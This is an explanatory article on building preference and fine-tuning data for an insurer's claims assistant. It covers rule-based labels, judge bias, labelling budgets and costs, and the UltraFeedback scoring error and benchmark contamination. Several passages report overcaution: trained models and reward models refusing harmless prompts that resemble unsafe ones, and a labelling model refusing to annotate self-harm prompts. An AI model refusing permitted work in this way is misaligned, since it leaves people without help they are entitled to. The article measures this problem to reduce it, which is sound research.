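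With rules, the insurer edits one rule and recomputes the labels, and only the first pair changes. But the new rule depends on the type of loss and the amount. If amounts didn't matter under the old policy, the insurer probably never stored them. A judge model would then have to read every message again, and claims handlers would have to check a sample of the results.

Neither method fixes the last pair. Its label is still correct, since the polite answer is better, but training on it would teach the assistant to refer a claim it should approve. The insurer needs a new answer for that pair and must replace any reference responses that send small claims to a handler. It then has to retrain the model, whichever way it made the labels.

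Snorkel AI, which sells software for programmatic labelling, describes a similar assistant for car insurance in an undated company post, *Walking safely before building flying saucer seatbelts*. Its staff wrote templates that generated acceptable and unacceptable requests from the policy. After less than five hours of this work, the assistant rejected 98% of invalid claims, up 12.3 points. The company writes that a customer can put a revised policy through the same pipeline, but it reports no results for a revision.

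A company can avoid retraining for some checks. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an open-weight model that classifies text using a written policy the user supplies, so a new policy can take effect with the next request. The model is meant for safety classification. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets still do better on complex tasks, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

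### Recording how each label came about

Rule-based rewards combine the judge's probabilities through fitted weights, which makes it hard to explain why one answer scored higher than another. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) tested a method that keeps every step of the explanation.

A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, first fills in ten attributes. Six describe the prompt: its topic, whether the user mentions learning, history or fiction as a purpose, and whether the user wants a method or step-by-step instructions. The other four describe the answer, such as whether it is a refusal and whether it gives substantive information. The model describes each prompt once and uses that description for both answers in a pair. In an earlier version, it described the prompt again with each answer, and the two descriptions differed in 291 of 481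 pairs.

Eight written rules turn the attributes into one of five verdicts. From best to worst, these are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. For example, if the topic is sensitive, the user wants a method and the answer is a refusal, the verdict is "justified refusal". The answer with the better verdict is labelled as the preferred one in the pair. If the verdicts tie or no rule applies, the pair gets no label.

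Lyu and Rahmani checked the rules with a solver, a program that can prove whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. They found that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same answer. However, no rule covers 476 of the 5,120 possible combinations of attributes. Most of these gaps concern subjects outside the listed topics, so a refusal to answer a question about gambling, for example, gets no verdict. The others involve sensitive questions where the user gives no purpose and doesn't ask for instructions. The gaps removed only five of the 481 pairs, and ties removed another 11.

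An auditor can recompute all 465 remaining labels without running the language model again. In one pair, the prompt is a request for examples of boring and entertaining advertising by lawyers. The first answer gives some and the second declines. The record shows that the model marked the topic as harmless and the second answer as a refusal, and it includes the rule that made the refusal unjustified. An auditor who disagrees can point to the attribute, the rule or the ranking. Similar records would let the insurer list every label that depended on the clause about claims handlers. The study didn't test whether people find more errors with such records.

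#### Agreement with human raters

Even a perfectly reproducible label can be wrong, so Lyu and Rahmani compared the prompt attributes the model assigned with the most common human answer, using 200 prompts annotated by six people.

| Attribute of the prompt | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 78.6% | 0.72 |
| Mentions learning or research | 78.5% | 0.48 |
| Set in a specific past | 96.9% | 0.71 |
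| Fictional | 100.0% | 1.00 |
| Asks for a method | 93.7% | 0.87 |
| Asks for step-by-step instructions | 76.4% | 0.46 |

These figures exclude ties between the raters, as well as eight prompts for which the model gave no usable output. All eight were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm. Instead of filling in the attributes, the model refused and advised seeking help. It failed on more than a third of the self-harm prompts, even though its overall success rate was 96%. Nobody checked the four attributes that describe answers.

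The model marked 43 prompts as requesting step-by-step instructions when the raters had not, and it also marked every prompt that the raters had. Such errors don't always change a label. When Lyu and Rahmani switched this attribute off for the 109 labels where it was on, only two labels reversed. Most of the others stayed the same because the model had also marked the prompt as asking for a method.

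#### Refusal results

They then used each set of labels for five DPO training runs on Google's Gemma 4 12B. They measured refusals on 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones and on 655 toxic prompts.

| Labels | Pairs | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 45.2% | 86.1% |
| Recorded derivations | 465 | 40.8% | 85.0% |
| Earlier version of the method | 465 | 43.8% | 84.7% |
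| Recorded derivations | 443 | 40.5% | 85.0% |
| Llama as an ordinary judge | 443 | 45.6% | 84.8% |

The model trained on recorded derivations refused harmless prompts 3.0 percentage points less often than the model trained on the earlier labels, although only 65 labels differed. It refused them 5.1 points less often than the model trained on the judge's labels. Neither comparison showed a detectable difference on toxic prompts.

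Lyu and Rahmani call both comparisons exploratory. They designed the comparison with the judge after seeing the main results, and it used pairs selected from the rule-based method's own output. It therefore doesn't show that rules are generally better than a judge. The refusal detector only matches set phrases in the first 400 characters, so it doesn't measure whether an answer is useful, or whether an answer to a toxic prompt is a safe alternative.

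### Cases that nobody foresaw

The solver can find combinations of attributes that no rule covers, but it can't find distinctions that the attributes leave out. Under Lyu and Rahmani's rules, a substantive answer to a dangerous request counts as harmful even if it offers a safe alternative, because no attribute distinguishes it from an answer that offers none. The insurer would have the same problem if its rules recorded that an answer approved a claim but not whether the customer's policy had lapsed.

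A larger set of rules covers more cases, but most are irrelevant to any one pair of answers. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. They trained a small model to choose five for each pair, favouring rules that fit the prompt and on which the two answers differ most. A judge model scores both answers on those five rules, and the answer with the higher average is labelled as the better one. A reward model trained this way scored 95.1% on the safety part of RewardBench, compared with 93.9% using all 100 rules and 93.3% using five random rules.

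The group also relabelled pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's human-labelled dataset. With 5,000 pairs, the new labels produced a safety score of 93.7%, compared with 91.2% for the human ones. But the reward model trained on the new labels did worse on safe prompts that contain alarming words, scoring 89.6% compared with 94.0%. It more often preferred a refusal where an answer would have been fine. At OpenAI, the human labels led to needless refusals, so a company has to test for this problem with either kind of label.

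### Biases of the judge model

Rules still depend on a model to determine whether they apply. When Lyu and Rahmani used three language models to assign six attributes to each of 2,572 prompts, all three assigned the same values for all six attributes on only 26% of the prompts. Replacing Llama's attributes with those from another model, GLM-4.5-Air, reversed 46 of the 465 labels and left ten items without a label.

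Running the same judge twice won't expose a consistent bias. Lyu and Rahmani cite a 2026 study by Norman and colleagues in which two judges used in commercial products gave very stable verdicts (reliability above 0.95) but were strongly influenced by the order of the answers. Asking about one answer at a time avoids this order bias, but it doesn't prevent a shared misreading of the policy.

People who review a judge's labels may also miss its mistakes. *DALL* (2026), which describes a labelling system, warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily. The insurer's claims handlers should therefore label their sample before they see the judge's labels.

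### Other ways to reduce hand labelling

Labelling functions are small programs that each vote on a label or abstain. One might mark any message containing "burst pipe" as escape of water, and another might look for "leak". A statistical model estimates each function's reliability from how often the functions agree, then combines their votes. Snorkel popularised this approach, called weak supervision. *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) measured how many hand labels weak supervision can replace. On four of six older benchmarks, fewer than 200 hand labels were enough to match it. Two more realistic tasks, one of which sorted bank customers' questions into 77 types, needed more than 1,000. All of these tasks had a fixed list of labels. The insurer could use labelling functions to sort messages by type of loss, but they would be less help in judging whether an answer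 is sympathetic.

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) describes an active-learning method that Google published in August 2025 and developed for tasks such as finding unsafe advertisements. A language model labels a large pool of examples, software finds groups where its positive and negative labels overlap, and experts label only examples from those groups. According to PulseAugur's *Google AI develops active learning to cut LLM training data by 10,000x*, this cut the training data from 100,000 examples to under 500 and improved agreement with experts by up to 65%.

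The evidence for active learning is weaker for preference pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared it with random selection for a form of DPO in which the model keeps writing new answers and a judge labels them. With the same number of labels, active learning gave no consistent improvement, and each round took about 20 times as long. Its clearest benefit was preventing some training runs of a weak 2-billion-parameter model from collapsing. The experiments tested one selection method on models of up to 7 billion parameters. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) report that their selection methods need fewer labels than existing ones. An insurer could first label a few hundred random pairs and use them to check whether active learning is worth the extra work.

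Models can also write the training examples. In the Self-Instruct method, GPT-3 started from 175 tasks written by people and produced about 52,000 new instructions with answers. Self-Instruct (2022) reported that only 54% of a sample of 200 were valid in every part. Later methods give the model a more specific request. OpenAI's researchers, for instance, asked for a refusal with a particular flaw, checked for the flaw, and asked again if it was missing.

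Training on model-written data can make a model worse. Oh and colleagues saw this happen when a weak judge labelled the model's own answers. The judge often preferred the new model's answers to the old model's more than 90% of the time, while accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10%. Stronger judges caused less damage. OpenAI's model learned from model-written refusals mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. It scored 74.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 75.6% for the model trained on human safety labels, a difference within the margin of error. Because the decline that Oh and colleagues found was not visible in the judge's scores, a company that trains on model-written data also needs regression tests of general ability that don't depend on the same judge.

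## How many examples to buy, and of which kind

After choosing how to label its data, the insurer has to decide how many examples to pay for. Hassan's group at Huawei found this number hard to estimate, but two experiments from 2025 give partial answers. One is about predicting how quickly a model will learn a task, and the other compares ways to split a budget between reference responses and preference pairs.

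### The 1,000 examples behind LIMA

An early answer was that 1,000 good examples are enough. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used SFT to train a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves, and drew 50 from an existing collection. Crowdworkers who compared answers to 300 prompts judged LIMA's at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and tended to prefer LIMA's to those of a model trained on 52,000 machine-written examples. In tests on a smaller model, filtering out poor answers raised its score by about half a point on a six-point scale, while adding more examples of the same kind did little.

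Zhou and colleagues explained this with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns nearly everything it knows in pre-training, and alignment only teaches it which style and format to use. *LIMIT* (2023), which repeated the experiment on other models, supports part of this. A GPT-4 judge preferred the models trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples, but those models did worse on standard benchmarks than models trained on ordinary instruction data. Mixing 1,000 examples of each kind improved both results.

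Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, cite critics who found that performance on many tasks levels off only after much more training. They defend a more precise version of the hypothesis by measuring how long a program has to be to make a pre-trained model good at a task. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough. But that figure leaves out the data used to find the program, so it is little help in deciding how many labels to buy.

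LIMA's safety results are a better guide for the insurer, because a rule against promising payment is more like refusing a harmful request than like setting a tone. The training set had only 13 examples of harmful or hostile requests, and the model responded safely to just six of ten prompts with malicious intent.

### Measuring how quickly a model learns a task

Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied 30 tasks, mostly classification and multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each task with between 50 and 5,000 examples. The median accuracy was 49% without fine-tuning, 82% with 500 examples, 92% with 2,500 and 94% with 5,000. The model improved sharply with the first 50 examples on some tasks but hardly improved on others until it had many more. Its accuracy on a task before fine-tuning was a poor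 predictor of which would happen.

To compare tasks, Je and Raffel rescaled accuracy so that 0 is the model's score before fine-tuning and 1 is the best attainable score. For the best attainable score they used human accuracy, or the model's own best result if that was higher. They then measured the area under the curve (AUC):

$$\text{AUC}=\int_0^1 f(x)\,dx,\qquad x=\frac{\log_2 n}{\log_2 5000}$$

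Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $f(x)$ is the rescaled accuracy. An AUC near 1 means a few examples are enough, and an AUC near 0 means most of the improvement comes late.

Je and Raffel first define the area as a plain average over all budgets from 0 to 5,000, so it is easy to miss that their experiments use a logarithmic axis, on which the halfway point is only about 71 examples. Reading their published areas on an ordinary axis gives the wrong number of examples, sometimes by a factor of more than ten.

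### Predicting the curve from 32 labels

Measuring the whole curve requires the labels that a company is trying not to buy, so Je and Raffel estimate the area from 32 labelled examples.

They first run the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled examples and record how much probability it gives to its own answers. From the tenth with the lowest confidence, they pick 32 at random and have those labelled. For each one they compute a gradient, which shows how each weight would have to move to reduce the loss on that example. They then compare the gradients two at a time using cosine similarity:

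$$\cos(g_i,g_j)=\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}$$

The result is 1 if both examples change the weights in the same direction, 0 if the directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. In a model with only two weights, gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a similarity of 0. Je and Raffel take the median over all 496 pairs. Intuitively, if the examples change the weights in similar directions, learning from one also helps with the others, so the model should need fewer of them. Je and Raffel leave a fuller theory to future work.

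A straight line fitted to the other tasks turns the median similarity into a predicted area. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it is approximately:

$$\widehat{\text{AUC}}=0.310+0.545\times\text{median similarity}$$

The last step assumes that the learning curve has the shape $f(x)=x^p$. The area under that curve is $1/(p+1)$, so $p=(1-\text{AUC})/\text{AUC}$. To reach a rescaled accuracy of $y$, the model needs

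$$n=5000^{\,y^{1/p}}$$

examples. Suppose the median similarity is 0.228. The predicted area is then 0.434, which gives $p=1.30$. To get 95% of the attainable improvement, $x$ has to be $0.95^{1/1.30}=0.961$, and $5000^{0.961}$ is about 3,600 examples.

Je and Raffel measured the area of 0.434 for Banking77, in which a model sorts bank customers' questions into 77 types. The table applies the same formula to two more of their tasks. In Circa, the model interprets indirect answers to questions, and in BoolQ it answers yes-or-no questions about a passage.

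| Task | Measured area | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Best attainable accuracy | Examples for 80% of the improvement | Examples for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circa | 0.671 | 11% | 92% | 220 | 2,150 |
| Banking77 | 0.434 | 33% | 93% | 1,310 | 3,600 |
| BoolQ | 0.165 | 85% | 90% | 3,460 | 4,590 |

On an ordinary axis, the formula would give about 3,170 examples instead of 220 for Circa at 80%.

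The percentages are shares of the total improvement, so the same percentage can mean a different gain in accuracy on each task. For Banking77, going from 80% to 95% of the improvement takes about 2,300 more labels and raises accuracy from 81% to 90%. For BoolQ, the total improvement is only five points. A company should probably ask whether a five-point gain is worth having before it works out how many examples that would take.

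### How good the prediction is

Je and Raffel report an error of 8.6%, which is an average error of 0.086 in the predicted area, so the error in the number of examples can be much larger. For Banking77 at 80% of the improvement, an area 0.086 too high or too low would change the estimate from 1,310 examples to about 800 or 1,900.

The rank correlation between gradient similarity and the measured area was 0.675, where 1 would mean that both put the tasks in the same order. Three simpler predictors had errors of 0.124 to 0.133, about the same as guessing the average area of the other 29 tasks (about 0.128). Gradient similarity reduces that error by a third, which is useful but leaves plenty of uncertainty.

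The formula is also likely to overestimate the area for the slowest tasks. If the gradients are unrelated, the median similarity is 0 and the formula predicts an area of 0.31, but seven of the 30 tasks had a smaller area.

Je and Raffel estimated the savings by comparing three ways of buying data. A company can buy labels in steps and retrain after each step, buy all 5,000 at once, or buy the predicted number and add more if the model falls short. The table shows the average waste for each.

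| Share of best attainable performance | Buying in steps | Buying all 5,000 | Using the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 extra training runs | 3,860 unneeded labels | 219 unneeded labels, 1 extra run |
| 80% | 4 extra runs | 3,209 unneeded labels | 748 unneeded labels, 1 extra run |
| 90% | 5 extra runs | 2,602 unneeded labels | 701 unneeded labels, 1 extra run |
| 95% | 5 extra runs | 1,699 unneeded labels | 1,115 unneeded labels, 1 extra run |

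The prediction saves hundreds of labels compared with buying everything. Compared with buying in steps, it takes fewer training runs but more labels. At the 95% level, that means four fewer runs and 1,115 extra labels, so if a label costs a dollar, the prediction saves money only when each run costs more than about $280.

The insurer could use this method to plan a system that sorts messages by type of loss. The method would be harder to use for the claims assistant, because nobody knows the best attainable score for a sympathetic reply. Je and Raffel tested ten more tasks, including four in which the model writes short answers, and the average error rose to 0.109. The predictions were less accurate on two broad exam benchmarks, where the model stayed below about 75% of human performance even with 10,000 examples.

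The 32 labels are also enough only if someone has already fitted the line for the base model being used. The line differs between Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, and fitting it as Je and Raffel did takes 210 training runs.

### Reference responses or preference pairs

The second experiment tested how to divide a fixed data budget between SFT and preference examples. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) carried out more than 1,000 training runs on four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions, and solving primary-school maths problems. Their main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and their budgets went up to 20,000 examples. They used 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of each budget for SFT and the rest for preference data. They trained on the preference data with DPO, and repeated some runs with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation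 (KTO), a method that learns from answers marked as good or bad.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With larger budgets, results improved as the share of preference data rose, and three preference pairs for each reference response was often a good mix. Dividing the budget badly can waste a lot of money: on three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. On maths, even the best mix was only modestly better than SFT alone.

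Leaving out SFT completely was a mistake, especially in maths. The researchers call this the cold-start problem. In one of their test questions, one pair of heels costs $33, a second pair costs twice as much, and a pair of boots costs $5 more than both together, so the boots cost $104. The untrained model answered "$200" with no working. After DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, it produced numbered steps, but they made no sense and the last several were identical. A model trained on 1,000 reference responses laid out its working properly but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it. A model trained on the same 1,000 responses and then on 9,000 preference pairs got the right answer.

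If the reference model never writes out its reasoning, DPO's penalty for moving away from that model discourages the format that the training is meant to teach. Using the first tenth of the budget for SFT fixed this and raised maths scores by 15 to 20%. Weakening the penalty helped only slightly.

These were base models without the vendor's usual alignment training. An insurer that starts from a model already trained to follow instructions would probably have less of a cold-start problem, except where it wants an unusual format. The machine-readable line at the end of each answer might be such a case, and a few hundred reference responses would be cheap protection.

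#### How exact the split has to be

*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on models of up to 14 billion parameters and found that many splits work nearly as well as the best one. On most tasks, the splits that scored within 10% of the best covered 55% to 75% of the possible range. This near-optimal share was generally larger when reference responses cost more than preference pairs. Results with group relative policy optimisation showed similar patterns but were noisier.

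A tolerance of 10% can be generous. On the helpfulness task, fine-tuning raised one model's score from about 2.0 to about 2.3. A split that reached only 2.07 would count as nearly optimal despite achieving less than a quarter of that improvement.

Wang and colleagues recommend choosing a split by training a small model from the same family on five different splits, then taking the middle of the range that works well. In their tests on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, this came within 5% of the larger model's best score 94.3% of the time. But one of the five splits has only reference responses and another has only preference pairs, so to plan a purchase of 5,000 examples this way, the insurer would first need 5,000 of each. The researchers could use public datasets, but the insurer would have to use model-written substitutes, and the study didn't test whether a split chosen on those also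 suits human labels.

They also excluded budgets below 5,000 examples from their main analysis because the results were too erratic. The insurer should therefore treat a quarter for SFT as a reasonable starting point and spend little on refining it. Both studies trained and tested one skill at a time, whereas the claims assistant has to learn its rules, tone and vocabulary together.

### What 5,000 examples cost on paper

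Raghavendra and colleagues price a human-written response at $0.50 to $1.00 and a human preference at $0.67. If a quarter of the examples are for SFT, a 5,000-example project needs 1,250 responses and 3,750 preference pairs. The responses would cost $625 to $1,250 and the preferences about $2,500, or roughly $3,100 to $3,800 in total. When the researchers had GPT-4o do the same work for their maths data, they paid $0.0023 per response and $0.0011 per preference. At those prices, the whole project would cost $7.

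The human prices are much too low for the insurer. The first, from *Dynabench* (2021), is the cost of collecting and checking examples for three classification datasets. Each example is a pair of short texts with a label for whether one follows from the other, so the price doesn't include writing careful answers to customers. The second, from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), is calculated from Google Cloud's price list, at 11 cents per 50 words for 304 words of reading. It leaves out the cost of training the raters and any extra pay for experts.

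The price of model-written labels also varies, and can be much higher than "a fraction of a cent". *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates about $0.0025 per example for a model running on one's own hardware, but $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro, at a generous allowance of 10,000 tokens. At that price, 5,000 labels would cost $1,800. In the same study, having three crowdworkers label an example cost £0.41 in total.

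A low price per label can also hide waste. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared people and language models at deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. Crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 they had paid, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Carefully recruited local students cost $68.75.

### The same project with the insurer's own experts

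AI companies rarely disclose what they pay for expert labels, so the insurer has to estimate. The students' rate of $68.75 per 100 examples is a documented starting point. People in that study needed one to two hours per 100 examples, so the rate works out at roughly $34 to $69 an hour, and a claims handler may well cost more than a student.

The budget below assumes a rate of $48 an hour (80 cents a minute), ten minutes to write a response, and three minutes to compare two answers or review a response. It also allows for redoing a tenth of the work, in line with the tenth of samples that NVIDIA dropped from HelpSteer2.

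| Work | Minutes per item | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write 1,250 reference responses | 10 | $10,000 |
| Compare 3,750 pairs of answers | 3 | $9,000 |
| Have a second handler review every response | 3 | $3,000 |
| Have a second handler compare 750 of the pairs again | 3 | $1,800 |
| Redo 125 responses and 375 comparisons | 10 and 3 | $1,900 |
| Write and review 500 answers for testing | 13 | $5,200 |
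| Total | | $30,900 |

This total is eight to ten times the estimate from the published prices. Nearly 40% of it is for review, corrections and test data, costs that the two experiments avoided by using existing datasets and benchmarks. At $34 to $69 an hour, the total would be about $22,000 to $44,000. If three handlers compared every pair, as NVIDIA's raters did, the comparisons alone would cost $27,000.

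The work would take about 640 hours, or 80 working days for one person. The insurer could reduce that time by having a model draft the responses for handlers to correct, but the handlers would have to read the drafts carefully enough to catch any promise of payment.

Computing costs hardly matter at this scale. Raghavendra and colleagues put the rental price of their type of graphics processor at about $1.75 an hour, and training on 10,000 maths examples took about an hour. But a company that has to build a labelling tool and a training pipeline could easily spend more on engineers than on labels. Raghavendra and colleagues assume that engineers' time is the same for SFT and preference training, so they leave it out of their comparison, and the table above leaves it out too.

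Buying in steps looks better with reference responses at $8 each than it did at a dollar a label. Buying 1,115 unneeded responses to avoid four training runs would cost about $2,200 per run avoided. The insurer could start with the 500 test answers and 500 reviewed reference responses, for $10,400. SFT alone is the best choice at that size anyway, and the test results would show whether the model is still improving.

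The insurer should repeat each run with different random selections of the training data. Je and Raffel found that changing the selection typically moved accuracy by two or three points at 500 examples or fewer, and that going from 200 to 500 examples raised median accuracy by only about three points. If the insurer compared just one run at each of two sizes, it could therefore stop too early or buy several thousand labels for no benefit.

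## How a scoring error spread through copies of UltraFeedback

Anyone can download a public preference dataset, change it and publish the result, so a mistake can reach models whose developers never saw the original data. This happened with UltraFeedback, an open 2023 dataset labelled by GPT-4. Some of its worst answers had top scores, and some of its prompts came from a test that developers later used to evaluate models trained on the data.

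### From several scores to one label

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) took 63,967 prompts from six public collections. These included conversations from ShareGPT, a large set of language tasks called FLAN, and all the questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human misconceptions. For each prompt, the researchers picked four models at random from a pool of 17 and collected an answer from each.

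GPT-4 scored the answers in two ways. First it read all four together and rated each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Then it read each answer separately, wrote a critique and gave an overall score of up to 10. As a check, three students compared 400 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback and three test sets. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another. With ties allowed, random choices would have agreed 33% of the time.

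The H4 team at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, turned the scores into pairs for DPO by choosing the highest-scoring answer and rejecting one of the other three at random. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) explains that rejecting a random answer instead of the worst one adds variety and makes the task harder. The team used the pairs to train Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 7.34 out of 10 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for a version of Llama 2 ten times its size. The team also published the pairs, and other developers trained models on them.

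### Bad answers with perfect scores

In November 2023, Argilla, which makes software for reviewing data, sorted the pairs by the score of the chosen answer. Some of the answers at the top were poor but had an overall score of 10. Argilla's staff displayed GPT-4's critiques beside the scores and saw that the critiques of these answers were very negative. They soon found hundreds of cases and later traced the problem to about 2,000 examples. Recording a 1 as a 10 would produce this pattern. Argilla's *Introducing Notus* adds another clue, that chosen answers with higher overall scores seemed to come from weaker models.

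Here is an invented record of the same kind, using the insurer's question about a burst pipe.

| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refers the customer to a handler | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 | 8 |
| Promises that the insurer will pay | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.50 | 10 |
| Quotes the policy with no next step | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.50 | 6 |
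| Gives a next step but no explanation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.75 | 7 |

The promise of payment wins on the overall score but ranks last of the four answers on the average. If the randomly chosen loser were the first answer, DPO would train the assistant to do what company policy forbids.

Sorting exposed the error because the wrong scores were all at the top of the scale. Sorting wouldn't have helped much if some 4s had become 7s. A company that stores two kinds of score can look for errors like that by listing every answer whose two scores differ widely. It should also keep any written reasons for the scores, because Argilla would have had less evidence of the error without GPT-4's critiques.

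The documentation made the error harder to trace. Tunstall and colleagues wrote that they chose the answer with the "highest mean score", which sounds like the average of the four ratings. According to Argilla, the published pairs used the overall score instead. A developer who relied on the paper could have concluded that Zephyr's data was unaffected.

### Notus and Zephyr

Argilla made new pairs by choosing the answer with the highest average rating and rejecting a random answer with a lower one. It then trained a model called Notus, starting from the same SFT model as Zephyr.

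| Test | Zephyr | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| AlpacaEval (win rate against an older OpenAI model) | 90.60% | 91.42% |
| ARC (science questions) | 62.03% | 64.59% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 61.07% | 63.03% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 12.74% | 15.16% |
| TruthfulQA | 57.45% | 54.37% |

The gains were small. Notus's lead on AlpacaEval is smaller than the uncertainty of about one point that Tunstall and colleagues report for Zephyr's score. Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* says the preference data is the only difference between the models, but *Introducing Notus* also mentions small corrections to the training settings.

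The comparison reflects both the scoring error and the switch to the average. The new rule changed the winner for about 30,000 of 63,000 prompts, but Argilla had identified only about 2,000 faulty examples, so most of the changes must have come from the switch. Argilla left open whether the overall scores would work better once corrected.

Changing nearly half the winners had little effect because a new winner usually creates a different pair rather than reversing the old one. If the losers are chosen at random, the same two answers appear in the opposite order in about one in nine of the changed cases, or roughly 3,300 pairs. In many of the others, both the old and the new label could be reasonable.

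### What a single label hides

Averaging the ratings avoids the faulty scores, but it lets a high rating on one quality make up for a low rating on another. Suppose an answer that promises payment gets 5 for instruction-following and helpfulness but only 3 for truthfulness and honesty. Its average of 4.0 beats the 3.75 of an accurate but curt answer rated 3, 3, 5 and 4. The insurer should remove answers that break its rules before using an average to choose among the rest.

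*Helpful or Safe?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined how UltraFeedback's single label handles conflicts between helpfulness and safety. It used reward models to rescore 500 random pairs. Two general-purpose models agreed with the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of the pairs. A third scorer, trained to judge safety, agreed on only 45.2%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. The study concludes that the labels reflect a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety and shouldn't be treated as a universal measure of quality.

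That seems right, but the single label is only part of the cause. Safety wasn't one of the four qualities that GPT-4 rated, so keeping the ratings separate wouldn't provide a safety rating. Cui and colleagues also say they didn't deliberately add conversations about safety. An ordinary request for a recipe may give a safety scorer little to assess, which could explain some of the disagreement. The insurer would have a similar problem if it bought ratings for clarity and tone and later wanted to know which answers complied with its policy.

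### Test questions in the training data

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) pointed out the other fault, which was that UltraFeedback contained questions from TruthfulQA. Tunstall and colleagues had used TruthfulQA to check whether fine-tuning had made Zephyr less truthful, without knowing that Zephyr had trained on questions from it. Argilla hadn't known either, and warned that the TruthfulQA scores of Zephyr and its own model were probably inaccurate.

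Cui and colleagues included TruthfulQA partly because its reference answers make it easier for a judge to assess honesty. If GPT-4 preferred responses that matched them, a model trained on the pairs could also learn some of the test's answers from the labels.

There are three common ways to look for contamination:

- **Exact matching** finds test questions that also appear in the training data, usually after software has removed differences in capital letters and punctuation. It misses a question if someone has changed one word.
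- **Overlapping word sequences** can find a question inside a longer prompt. Cui and colleagues searched for shared sequences of 13 words and removed 48 contaminated examples.
- **Embedding similarity** can find paraphrases. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and software looks for texts whose embeddings are close together. Somebody then has to read the borderline cases, because two questions can be similar without being the same.

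Cui and colleagues searched for 13-word overlaps with three chat benchmarks, but not with TruthfulQA. They advised others to check the dataset against their own tests before using it. Including TruthfulQA in the search would still have missed its questions of fewer than 13 words. The insurer's test questions may be just as short, such as the eight-word "Does my policy pay for a burst pipe?"

Deleting every UltraFeedback row marked "TruthfulQA" may not remove every TruthfulQA question, because the source label only gives the collection that a prompt came from. The same question could also have arrived through FLAN, which combines many existing tasks, or through a ShareGPT user who pasted it into a chat. A reliable clean-up therefore has to compare the text of every row with the TruthfulQA test.

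It is hard to tell how much the contamination raised scores. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, trained a Llama model on several open preference datasets. Its TruthfulQA score rose from 46.8% to 50.3% with UltraFeedback, but to 56.2% with a code-only dataset. An increase alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorised the answers. Training the same model with and without the contaminated rows would be a better test.

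### Which copies are still in use

Several groups published corrected versions. Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo* lists those from Argilla.

| Copy | Made from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| H4's binarised copy | UltraFeedback | Turns overall scores into pairs |
| AI2's cleaned copy | H4's binarised copy | Removes TruthfulQA prompts |
| Argilla's binarised copy | UltraFeedback | Uses the average of the four ratings |
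| Argilla's cleaned copy | Argilla's binarised copy | Removes TruthfulQA prompts |
| Argilla's expanded copy | Argilla's cleaned copy | Keeps every rejected answer, not just one |

A corrected copy can still have another fault. Argilla's first one avoided the faulty overall scores but kept the TruthfulQA questions.

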